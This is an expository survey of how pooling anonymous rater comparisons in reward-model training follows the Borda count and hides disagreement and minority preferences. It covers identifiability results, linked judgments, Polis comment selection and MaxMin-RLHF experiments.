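The pooled data used to train a reward model record each choice but not who made it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the model. When many people supply the judgments, each rater's identity is hidden context.

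Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find more helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less often. Most users gain a little from this, while low-income students may not find out how they could afford college.

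Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of value when a response covers the grant, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10 points. Covering the grant is then worth 1.2 points to the average user. But if everyone picks the response that suits them better, the response that covers the grant loses 80% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 1.39 lower than the alternative. Any 80/20 split produces the same gap, so the scores would not change if low-income students gained 1,000 points instead of 10.

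Hidden context can also be the instructions that a rater followed. In a 2023 experiment with Llama-2-7B, a small language model, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on a mix of comparisons judged on helpfulness and comparisons judged on harmlessness, without labeling which were which. On "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness.

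### Why pooled scores follow the Borda count

With more than two responses, the pooled scores rank them by Borda count. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons between responses $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins, with $p(a,a)=\frac{1}{2}$. For a prompt with $n$ responses, the Borda count of $a$ is its average win rate:

$$B(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training gives $a$ a higher score than $b$ exactly when $B(a)>B(b)$. They assume unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

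The proof is short. At the lowest loss, a small change to any one score makes no difference, which requires

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_b p(a,b)=n\,B(a)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ against one copy of each response. It equals $h(r(a))$, where $h(t)=\sum_b\sigma(t-r(b))$ is the same function for every response. Since $h$ increases with $t$, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The usual penalty on large scores doesn't change the argument, because it only makes $h$ steeper.

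With numerical ratings, rater $i$ instead reports a value $u_i(a)$ for each response $a$, and least-squares regression chooses the score $r(a)$ that minimizes the average of $(r(a)-u_i(a))^2$. Each response's score can be fitted separately, so the best score is the mean of the raters' values. In the Pell Grant example, regression would favor covering the grant. This result depends on raters using the scale in the same way, and on the scale having room for strong feelings, which a scale from 0 to 4 may not have.

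For raters who always choose the response they value more, the Borda count can be written as

$$B(a)=\mathbb{E}_i\big[F_i(u_i(a))\big]$$

where $F_i(x)$ is the share of responses that rater $i$ values below $x$, with ties counted as half. Pooling therefore replaces each person's value for a response with its percentile among that person's own values. Someone who loves their first choice and someone who barely prefers it count the same.

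As a result, the pooled ranking can differ from the mean ranking even when a majority agrees with the mean on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. Sixty percent of raters value response $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value $b$ at 3 and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values $c$ at 2. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2. Sixty percent of raters prefer $a$ to $b$, 60% prefer $a$ to $c$, and 90% prefer $b$ to $c$. But the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so $b$ comes first because of its large margin over $c$.

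They also checked the theorem in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, while those above 0.8 were equally likely to be worth twice their number or nothing. The mean value keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda count falls by half there. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

### What happens to strength of preference

Real raters are somewhat inconsistent, and their inconsistency carries some information about how strongly they feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows how much of this information survives when ratings are pooled. Three equally common types of reader judge summaries of different lengths. Type 1 strongly prefers long summaries, type 2 strongly prefers short ones, and type 3 slightly prefers medium ones. Each reader chooses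 according to the Bradley-Terry model, using their own values.

| Summary | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Value to type 3 | Mean value | Win rate against the other two | Win rate if readers never wavered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% | 41.7% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% | 66.7% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% | 41.7% |

When readers compare medium with short, types 1 and 3 choose medium with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$, and type 2 chooses it with probability $\sigma(-3)=0.047$. The average is 0.503, and by symmetry it is the same when they compare medium with long. Medium therefore ranks first even though it has the lowest mean value.

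However, medium's score is only 0.013 above the others. Suppose that the starting model writes all three lengths equally often and that training reaches the optimum with $\beta=0.1$. The trained model would then write medium summaries 36% of the time. If the scores were the mean values instead, that share would be below 2%. If readers always chose the summary they preferred, medium would win two-thirds of its comparisons and the trained model would write it 99.8% of the time. Noisy choices help here by making medium win less often. Type 2 almost always rejects medium in favor of short, while the readers with only a mild preference for medium often choose short anyway.

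No method can reliably recover raters' mean valuation of an option from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two populations. In the first, half the raters value $b$ 3 points above $a$ and half value it 1 point below, so $b$ is 1 point better on average. In the second, half value $b$ 1 point above $a$ and half value it 3 points below, so $b$ is 1 point worse on average. If all raters choose what they prefer, both populations split 50/50, and no algorithm can distinguish them from the comparisons alone.

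Shirali and colleagues extended this result to raters who make noisy choices. If we multiply everyone's values in any population by 100, then add people with no preference until they make up 99% of the total, the mean doesn't change, but nearly all the comparisons are now random. They also showed that standard estimators cannot recover the variance of raters' values from anonymous data.

The mean may not be the right goal. Shirali and colleagues argue for it because comparisons reveal only the differences between the values a person assigns to options, and only a weighted average, such as the mean, gives the same ranking when a constant is added to all of one person's values. They regard the choice of weights as a social and political question. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous.

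### The ranking depends on which responses raters compared

If some responses appear in comparisons more often than others, a response's rank depends on its chance of beating a typical alternative in the dataset. With $D(b)$ the share of sampled alternatives that are $b$, the relevant quantity becomes

$$B_D(a)=\sum_b D(b)\,p(a,b)$$

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a small change in $D$ changes which response ranks highest. Half the raters value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest mean value and beats the first in direct comparisons with 50.2% of the votes. But the first does better against the third, winning 57% of the time compared with 52% for the second. If the first two responses are sampled equally often as alternatives, the second ranks highest when the third makes up 2% of the alternatives,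 but the first ranks highest when the third makes up 4%. More data would not help, because the calculation assumes unlimited data.

This matters in practice because developers usually generate the candidate responses with a language model, so the model's tendencies determine which alternatives are common. Near-copies of a response can have the same effect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of links between voting theory and machine learning, lists this sensitivity to "clones" as a known weakness of the Borda count.

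Shirali and colleagues looked for such reversals in real opinions using US surveys from the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and others (7%), and estimated each group's values from the share of its members who chose each answer. The mean value was highest for "not at all likely", the most common answer among Republicans. When all answers were sampled equally often, the Borda count was highest for "not too likely", which was each group's second or third choice. Changing the sampling distribution by a total variation distance of 0.2 gave a different answer the highest Borda count.

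Some change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 (20%) of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of the 306, a change with a total variation distance below 0.23 was enough. Respondents picked one answer from a list instead of comparing pairs, so the win rates come from a model of choice rather than observed comparisons. The analysis also assumes everyone in a political group has the same values.

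### When pooled preferences go in circles

Sometimes no ranking fits the pooled comparisons. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Two-thirds of raters then prefer 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1, each by $\ln 2$. Those gaps would total 2.08, but score gaps around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50/50 for every pair, the same prediction the model would make if no rater had a firm preference.

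Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such cycles interact with a model's ability to tell responses apart. "Representation" here means the list of numbers $\phi$ by which the model encodes a prompt and response, and has nothing to do with whether raters are represented. If two responses have the same encoding, they must get the same score. Let $\bar p$ be the true share of raters who prefer one response to another, and $\tilde p_\phi$ the average of that share over all pairs with the same encodings. The loss above the lowest possible then splits into two parts:

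$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^*=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

where $\Delta r$ is the score gap. The first part is the loss from failing to distinguish responses, which shrinks as the encoding becomes more detailed. The second is the loss from forcing the remaining preferences into a single set of scores. It tends to grow with detail because a model that distinguishes more responses meets more cycles.

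In the example above, a model that distinguishes all three responses has an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison, all of it in the second part. A model that cannot tell responses 1 and 3 apart has the same excess loss, but all of it is in the first part.

Dong and colleagues measured both parts on simulated data and on three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot answers. As the encoding became more detailed, the first part fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level. The rise in the total beyond that level is harder to interpret, since a perfectly fitted model could ignore the extra detail and should never do worse on the same comparisons. The rise must therefore come from imperfect fitting, or from encodings that lost some distinctions while gaining others. The firmer conclusion is that a more powerful reward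 model cannot remove the loss from cycles as long as it gives every response a single score.

### The case for pooling

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why RLHF works as well as it does despite these faults in pooling. Voting theory has a standard requirement called Condorcet consistency, which says that a response that beats every other by a majority should rank first. Pooled training can violate this, as in the example with means of 6, 2.8 and 2, where $a$ beats both rivals but ranks second. But Xiao and colleagues prove that the requirement holds when exactly one rater judges each pair, which is close to common practice. Every win rate is then 0 or 1, so the Borda count is the number of wins, and a response that wins all its comparisons ranks first. They also prove that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a consistent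 ranking, training recovers it.

This defense is weaker than it sounds because the "majority" on each pair is a single person. In the same example, if a different random rater judges each of the three pairs, $a$ wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and so does $b$. The theorem guarantees only that the scores will match the judgments in the dataset, which may not reflect the views of the population. It also treats each response's score as independent, but a real reward model also learns from other people's judgments of similar pairs, so it partly averages over raters again. Xiao and colleagues call the result "largely incidental", a side effect of the cost of hiring more raters.

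For datasets with several raters per pair, they suggest taking a majority vote on each pair before training. This satisfies Condorcet consistency and ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, but it discards how closely raters were split on each pair. Xiao and colleagues propose a separate requirement that would protect minorities. If the population consists of groups that each fit a Bradley-Terry model, the system's outputs should mix the groups' preferences in proportion to group size. They prove that standard reward modeling can violate this requirement.

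Pooling does little harm to the average user when raters largely agree. In most of the Pew questions, the Borda count and the mean gave the same ranking, probably because the political groups often answered alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the two rankings also match when raters' departures from the mean are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions vary much more on one response than on the other.

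Pooling also distorts weak preferences fairly little. If the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the strength of preference, win rates would give the raters' mean preference exactly. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences in value but flattens for large ones. Someone who values one response 4 points above another chooses it 98% of the time, so a preference ten times as strong can add only 2 percentage points.

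Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this flattening can cost. They define distortion as the highest achievable average value divided by the average value that a method delivers, in the worst case. Each person's values lie between 0 and 1, and a number $k$ sets how decisively people choose. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

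$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

With $k=5$, this is about 2.5, so even the best method can deliver as little as 40% of the achievable value. For large $k$, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this minimum, but it has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of responses. This is much better than in the standard theory of voting, which assumes people always choose what they prefer and where the worst case grows with the number of options.

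The guarantee no longer holds when a developer limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, as most do. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with $k$, or have no limit if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that trains a model to do well in head-to-head comparisons against any other model, keeps its distortion close to the minimum in both settings.

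Worst cases are weak evidence about typical ones. Shirali and colleagues trained a pooled reward model on comparisons from three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Its ranking agreed with the mean on 89.6% of test pairs.

### Minorities don't always lose

Pooling loses information about strength of preference, but minorities don't always lose. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, the outcome depends on the minority's size. All raters value one response at 0.5. The majority values a second response at 1, but the minority finds it offensive and values it at −10. If the minority is 10% of raters, the offensive response wins 56% of comparisons and ranks first, although its mean value is lower.

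The majority only mildly prefers the offensive response, so its members choose it just 62% of the time, while the minority almost never does. Once the minority reaches about 20% of the population, the inoffensive response ranks first, even though the other 80% prefer the offensive one. Ranking by mean value would protect the minority at any size above 4.5%. If raters always chose the response they preferred, the minority would need to be half the population for the inoffensive response to rank first.

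With three or more options, a minority's favorite can win even if every rater's preferences are consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. If each person's preference between two colors counts as one win, red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. Red ranks first because nobody puts it last, even though three of the five people like blue best.

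So the Borda count tends to favor options that most people find acceptable, whether a majority or a minority likes them best. It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue best claimed to like red least, red would fall to 4 wins and blue, still with 6, would rank first.

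## Theory of how many judgments each person must give

The 80/20 example in the first section showed that two different populations can produce the same pooled votes. In the settled population, 80% of people always choose $A$ and 20% always choose $B$. In the wavering population, everyone chooses $A$ 80% of the time. If each person judges the pair only once, we cannot tell the two populations apart, no matter how many people we ask.

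Now suppose each person judges the pair twice, independently. Nobody in the settled population gives mixed answers, but $2\times0.8\times0.2=32\%$ of people in the wavering population do. A dozen people are usually enough to tell the two populations apart, because the chance that none of twelve waverers gives mixed answers is only about 1%.

More generally, let $p_i$ be the chance that person $i$ chooses $A$, $\bar p$ the average of these chances, and $M$ the share of people who give mixed answers. Then

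$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i)=\bar p(1-\bar p)-\frac{M}{2}$$

The variance is 0.16 in the settled population and 0 in the wavering one. Single judgments reveal $\bar p$ but not $M$.

The second judgment helps only if the data show that both came from the same person. An arbitrary ID for each rater is enough. Many raters already judge hundreds of items (about 450 each in SBIC), so developers often have the extra judgments and only need to keep the IDs attached. Repeating a question exactly is riskier, because people who remember their first answer may give it again, which would make people whose answers would otherwise vary look consistent.

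### Why a better estimator is not enough

Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can recover the variance of people's preferences from anonymous data. An M-estimator assigns each data point a penalty that depends on the estimate, then picks the estimate with the lowest total penalty. Least squares, Bradley-Terry training, and most practical learning methods work this way.

The proof is based on how the total penalty behaves as the dataset grows. Each anonymous data point records only a pair of responses and which one the rater chose, so raters affect the average penalty for a pair only through the share who choose each response. Populations with the same shares therefore lead to the same estimate, however much their variances differ.

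For example, suppose that half the raters choose $A$ over $B$ with probability $\frac{2}{3}+\tau$ and the other half with probability $\frac{2}{3}-\tau$. For any $\tau$, $A$ gets two-thirds of the pooled votes on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if $\tau=0$, everyone values $A$ 0.69 points above $B$. If $\tau=0.3$, half the raters choose $A$ 97% of the time and the rest 37% of the time. The average gap in value is 1.41 points, and its variance across raters is 3.8, compared with 0 when $\tau=0$.

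Pairs of judgments linked to the same person solve this problem. Let $J_1$ be the chance that a random person chooses $A$ both times, and $J_2$ the chance that they choose $A$ and then $B$. Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance of the gap in value as

$$V\approx\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve. The numerator is the variance of $p_i$, and the denominator converts it from probabilities to values. Raters don't have to see the same pair twice. Researchers can train a model on linked judgments of different pairs, then use it to predict $J_1$ and $J_2$ for a repeated pair.

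In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary direct preference optimization favored a compromise response over the responses with the highest mean value. Adding the estimated variance to the training loss corrected this.

The formula treats the logistic curve as a straight line around the average, which works for moderate differences. With $\tau=0.3$, it gives 3.6 instead of 3.8. It can be far off when a minority has firm views. If 80% of raters value $A$ 6 points above $B$ and 20% value it 6 points below, the true variance is 23, but the formula gives 236. Linked judgments still show that the minority exists.

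Shirali and colleagues also considered a much richer dataset, in which every type of rater judges every pair. They looked for a loss that would train a language model directly on these judgments and produce the best model for the average rater. With more than three types, any such loss must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

Unanimous judgments are enough because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of everyone choosing $A$ rather than everyone choosing $B$ depend only on the sum of each person's gap in value between the two. In the earlier example with short, medium and long summaries, all three types agree on short versus medium 9% of the time. They choose short in 73% of those cases, which matches its higher mean value, but the other 91% of the data is discarded. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores instead.

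### How two comparisons can reveal the whole distribution

Two judgments per person on a single pair don't fully show how people differ. Suppose that in one population, a fifth of people choose $A$ 10% of the time and the rest choose it 60% of the time. In another, half choose $A$ 30% of the time and half choose it 70% of the time. In both populations, people choose $A$ half the time overall, and 29% of them choose it twice in two judgments. A third judgment distinguishes the populations, because 17.3% of people choose $A$ all three times in the first and 18.5% do in the second.

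Answers about other pairs can supply the missing information. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, proved that two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences, under strong assumptions. They describe each response to a prompt by a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi$, and each person by another list, $\theta$, of the same length. The value of the response to that person is

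$$u_\theta(\phi)=\theta\cdot\phi$$

This model assumes linear utility. A person prefers response 1 to response 2 if $\theta\cdot q$ is positive, where $q=\phi_1-\phi_2$. Every $\theta$ has length 1. The model also assumes that for every direction $q$, researchers can find a prompt and two responses that differ in exactly that direction.

One comparison per person is not enough to tell some populations apart. Suppose that texts vary only in length and formality. One population cares only about length, and half of it wants long texts while the other half wants short ones. Another population cares only about formality and is also evenly split. If each person makes one comparison between texts that differ in both respects, the votes split 50/50 in both populations.

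Suppose each person now compares a long formal text with a short casual one, and a long casual text with a short formal one. People who care about length choose the long text both times or the short text both times. People who care about formality choose one long text and one short one. Linking each person's two answers therefore shows whether people disagree about length or formality.

One comparison per person does identify the average $\theta$, which is all a developer needs to find the response with the highest mean value in this model. If researchers choose directions at random and average those for which a person prefers response 1, the result points along that person's $\theta$. Averaging over people gives

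$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big]$$

where $Q(q)$ is the share of people who prefer response 1 and $c_d$ is a constant close to $1/\sqrt{2\pi d}$.

This does not contradict the earlier result that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal people's mean valuation, because that proof relies on populations in which some people have much stronger preferences than others. Ge and colleagues rule out such populations by giving every $\theta$ the same length. Their model can represent someone who cares more about financial aid than about anything else, but not someone who has more at stake in every answer than other people do.

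Two comparisons per person also identify the spread. If $Q(q,q')$ is the share of people who prefer response 1 in both comparisons, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^\top]=\frac{1}{c_d^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q,q'}\big[Q(q,q')\,q\,q'^\top\big]$$

From this and $\bar\theta$, researchers can calculate how much the value of any response varies between people. A developer could then avoid responses that please some people at the expense of others, for example by scoring each response as its mean value minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

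The rest of the distribution follows from a similar argument. Single comparisons determine the average of any quantity that changes sign when all of a person's preferences are reversed, such as $\theta_1$ or $\theta_1^3$. They don't determine the averages of quantities that stay the same, such as $\theta_1^2$ or $\theta_1\theta_2$. But each of these is a product of two quantities that do change sign, and two answers from the same person determine its average. Ge and colleagues extend the result to people who choose inconsistently, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

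Researchers can also get this information from a single graded comparison per person, by asking whether each person strongly prefers response 1, meaning that $\theta\cdot q$ exceeds a threshold. If response 1 is long and response 2 is short but equally formal, half the people in the population divided over length will say yes, and nobody in the population divided over formality will. One such answer per person identifies the whole distribution for almost every threshold. However, everyone has to mean the same thing by "strongly", and researchers must control how far apart the two responses are as well as the direction in which they differ.

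### Which items each person judges

When there are hundreds of items, it also matters which ones each person sees. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues studied this problem in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) for Polis, an online platform where people post short comments on a public issue and vote on one another's. In a Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing, participants posted 197 comments but voted on only about 11 each.

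The task is to choose a short list of comments that represents the participants. Picking the most popular comments can leave almost half of the participants unrepresented. If 51% of people approve one set of comments and 49% approve another, the list may contain only comments approved by the larger group.

Halpern and colleagues instead require justified representation for a list of $k$ comments. If a group makes up at least $1/k$ of participants and its members all approve some comment in common, at least one of them must approve a comment on the list. With ten comments, the rule covers such groups of 10% or more, but the protection is weak because only one member has to be satisfied. In a stronger version, if a group makes up $\ell/k$ of participants and its members all approve the same $\ell$ comments, at least one of them must approve $\ell$ comments on the list.

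Suppose the list has room for two comments. Half the participants approve only comment 1, and the other half approve only comments 2 and 3. Each comment has 50% approval, but a representative list must include comment 1. Organizers can discover this only from people who voted on at least two of the three comments.

Organizers who decide in advance which comments each person will see don't know which ones to show together, so they have to cover a substantial share of all possible pairs. If each participant in the Taiwanese discussion had voted on ten random comments, only about two in a thousand would have voted on both comments in any given pair. Longer lists can depend on more complicated overlaps. Halpern and colleagues found cases where the required data grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. At that rate, doubling the number of comments multiplies the data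 needed by about 2,000.

Their adaptive method uses early votes to decide what later participants see. It starts with any $k$ comments and shows them to new participants along with a few others. It then scores the list $W$ by

$$S(W)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{a_i}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of participants and $a_i$ is the number of comments on the list that person $i$ approves. People who approve none contribute zero. The first comment that a person approves adds 1 to their total, but the second adds only a half, so the score favors comments that appeal to people who have nothing on the list yet. In the example, a list of comments 2 and 3 scores 0.75, while a list of comments 1 and 2 scores 1.

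The method finds the unlisted comment that would raise the score most and puts it in place of the listed comment whose removal would lower the score least. It repeats this until adding any other comment would raise the score by less than $1/k$. The list must then satisfy justified representation. If at least $n/k$ people approved the same unlisted comment and nothing on the list, adding that comment would raise the score by at least $1/k$, and the method would not have stopped. Participants only need to judge the current list and a few new comments at a time, so the number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than the number of comments.

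Halpern and colleagues tested the method on 13 Polis datasets, with 87 to 1,000 participants each. They simulated 20 votes per person and chose lists of 5, 7 or 10 comments. The basic method often missed their target, a sufficient condition for the stronger version of representation. An improved method, which reused earlier votes and showed promising comments more often, met the target in 83% of cases. Picking the most popular comments missed it in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote.

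However, most of those votes were predicted. The simulation needed a vote from every person on every comment, so Halpern and colleagues filled in the missing votes by matrix factorization. In the Taiwanese discussion, about 95% of the votes were missing. The tests therefore show that the method can represent groups that remain in the completed data. Matrix factorization can lose minority views, and if it made a small group's votes look like the majority's, the tests would wrongly count that group as represented. In real use, the method would collect votes from people instead of predicting them.

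### Choosing among three or more options

Asking people to choose among more than two options can also reveal disagreement. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two populations that look identical in pairwise comparisons but differ when people choose their favorite of three options.

| Measure | All six rankings equally common | Half rank $a,b,c$ and half rank $c,b,a$ |
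|---|---|---|
| Split on every pair | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Share whose favorite is $a$, $b$, $c$ | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| Variance of $a$'s rank | 0.67 | 1 |
| Variance of $b$'s rank | 0.67 | 0 |

They record such choices in a plurality matrix, which has a row for every set of two or more options and a column for every option. The entry $p_S(a)$ is the share of people who like $a$ best among the options in $S$. Pooled comparisons can fill only the rows for pairs, but the variance of an option's rank also depends on sets of three:

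$$\mathrm{Var}(a)=\sum_{b\ne a}p_{ab}(a)\big(1-p_{ab}(a)\big)+\sum_{\substack{b,c\ne a\\ b\ne c}}\big(p_{abc}(a)-p_{ab}(a)\,p_{ac}(a)\big)$$

Asking people to choose among three options adds $p_{abc}(a)$, the share of people who prefer $a$ to both $b$ and $c$. Each choice thus works like two linked comparisons by the same person, but doesn't require storing that person's identity. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly concludes that best-of-three choices can identify correlations between people's values for different responses, which pairwise comparisons cannot.

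Sets of three also make it possible to measure an option's divisiveness. For each rival, this measure compares the option's Borda count among people who prefer the option with its Borda count among people who prefer the rival. In an example with 15 options, 5% of people rank one option first and everyone else ranks it last. Its divisiveness is 14, the same as if the split were even. The variance of its rank is 9.3, compared with 49 for an even split. Divisiveness is therefore better than variance at flagging a small, firm minority, although it doesn't show the minority's size.

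No fixed number of options is always enough to tell two populations apart. For any $k$, Ouaguenouni and colleagues can construct two populations that make the same choices from every set of up to $k$ options but different choices from a larger set. Pairs are enough only if preferences have a known structure. For instance, if $a$, $b$ and $c$ lie in that order on a political spectrum and everyone prefers options closer to their own position, the share of people whose favorite is $b$ equals $p_{bc}(b)-p_{ab}(a)$.

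Larger sets require more people and more comparisons from each person. With ten options, the formula gives a requirement of about 74,000 people to estimate the results for every pair to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. For every set of three, the requirement is about 230,000 people, each making two comparisons instead of one. Longer rankings are more efficient. Ranking five options takes about seven comparisons but reveals a person's favorite in ten different sets of three.

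The analysis assumes that people answer without error. If everyone chose at random every time, the plurality matrix would look the same as if everyone had firm preferences and all rankings were equally common. Telling these cases apart would require questioning the same people repeatedly. A forced choice can also hide the lack of a clear preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous two-way choices are not enough to tell such a lack of preference from real disagreement, and studies surveys that let people abstain. Even then, an abstention doesn't prove that someone finds the options impossible to compare.

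### What identifiability does not promise

A distribution of preferences is identifiable if no other distribution would produce the same data. An identifiable distribution could be learned from unlimited data, but some populations are so similar that telling them apart takes a very large sample.

Twelve people were enough to distinguish the settled population from the wavering one. Suppose instead that 95% of people choose $A$ 80% of the time, while a minority of 5% choose $B$ 80% of the time. If each person judges the pair twice, 32% will give mixed answers. If everyone chose $A$ 77% of the time, the pooled votes would be the same, but 35.4% would give mixed answers. It takes about 1,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most preference datasets have at most five ratings per pair, so a model could detect such a minority only by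 combining evidence from many pairs.

The number of people needed also depends on $d$, the number of values used to describe each response. For the average $\theta$, Ge and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. Ignoring constant factors, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ the bound is 1,000 people for $d=10$ and 400,000 for $d=4{,}000$, which is more typical of a language model.

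Finer details of the distribution are much harder to estimate from two comparisons per person. For averages of products of four entries of $\theta$, the upper bound on the number of people needed grows with $d^2$ if each person makes four comparisons, but with $(d+1)^{14}$ if each makes two. When $d=10$, these factors are 100 and about 400 trillion. Because both are upper bounds, a better method might need far fewer people. Ge and colleagues have no bound yet for graded comparisons, because estimates can become unstable near certain thresholds.

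Worst-case guarantees can also require far more participants than are needed on real data. Under the formula from Halpern and colleagues, the basic adaptive method needs about 4.3 billion participants, each casting 20 votes, to choose 5 of 197 comments with 95% confidence. Their improved method usually met its target with 1,000 or fewer.

The choice of pairs also matters. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) finds that learning is more efficient when votes are less evenly split and when comparisons connect more of the responses. Developers can't pose every comparison that Ge and colleagues' proofs require, because they have to use responses that people or language models have written. If none of the available pairs differ in the quality that a minority cares about, asking each person more questions will not reveal the minority's preference. How much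 developers can learn from a restricted set of comparisons is still an open problem.

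## Training experiments with a minority of known size

In a training experiment, researchers decide what share of the ratings comes from each group, train a model on those ratings, and check the model's results for each group. If they change only the mix of raters, any change in the results must come from the mix or from chance, so these experiments can establish cause and effect.

### A limit on what one reward model can do

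Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, began with a mathematical bound. They treat the population as several groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model. As in the linear model of Ge and colleagues, a response's score is $\theta\cdot\phi$, but here $\theta$ holds the weights that a reward model learns. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights it would learn from unlimited pooled data, and $\theta_u$ the weights it would learn from group $u$ alone. Then

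$$\|\theta^*-\theta_u\|\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the ratings and $D$ is an upper limit on the length of $\phi$. The number $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between their preferences.

The bound holds because pooled training fits a weighted average of the groups' preferences. If a minority supplies 20% of the ratings, that average is four times as far from the minority's preferences as from the majority's. A second theorem extends the bound to the trained language model, which must serve the minority less well than a model trained for the minority alone.

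This impossibility result, as Chakraborty and colleagues call it, is limited. Two sets of weights can differ and still rank every pair of responses the same way. If the majority strongly prefers $A$ and the minority mildly prefers $A$, the pooled model misestimates the strength of both preferences but still picks the right response for everyone. The bound is also uninformative for a group whose preferences lie between those of two others, because $\epsilon$ is then negative. It takes experiments to find out how often a pooled reward model picks the wrong response for a minority.

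### Reward accuracy as the minority shrinks

In a small experiment with IMDb film reviews, Chakraborty and colleagues constructed a majority that always preferred the more positive of two reviews and a minority that always preferred the shorter one. The majority supplied 80% of the comparisons. The small language model GPT-2, trained with a single reward model, wrote very positive reviews but did little to keep them short.

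A larger experiment varied two groups' shares of the training data. GPT-4 simulated the raters, with a different prompt for each group, and the researchers trained a single reward model on the pooled comparisons. The table shows how often the reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

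| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average of the two groups | Average weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

With a majority-to-minority ratio of 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than chance, but its accuracy weighted by group size was almost the same as at 1:1.

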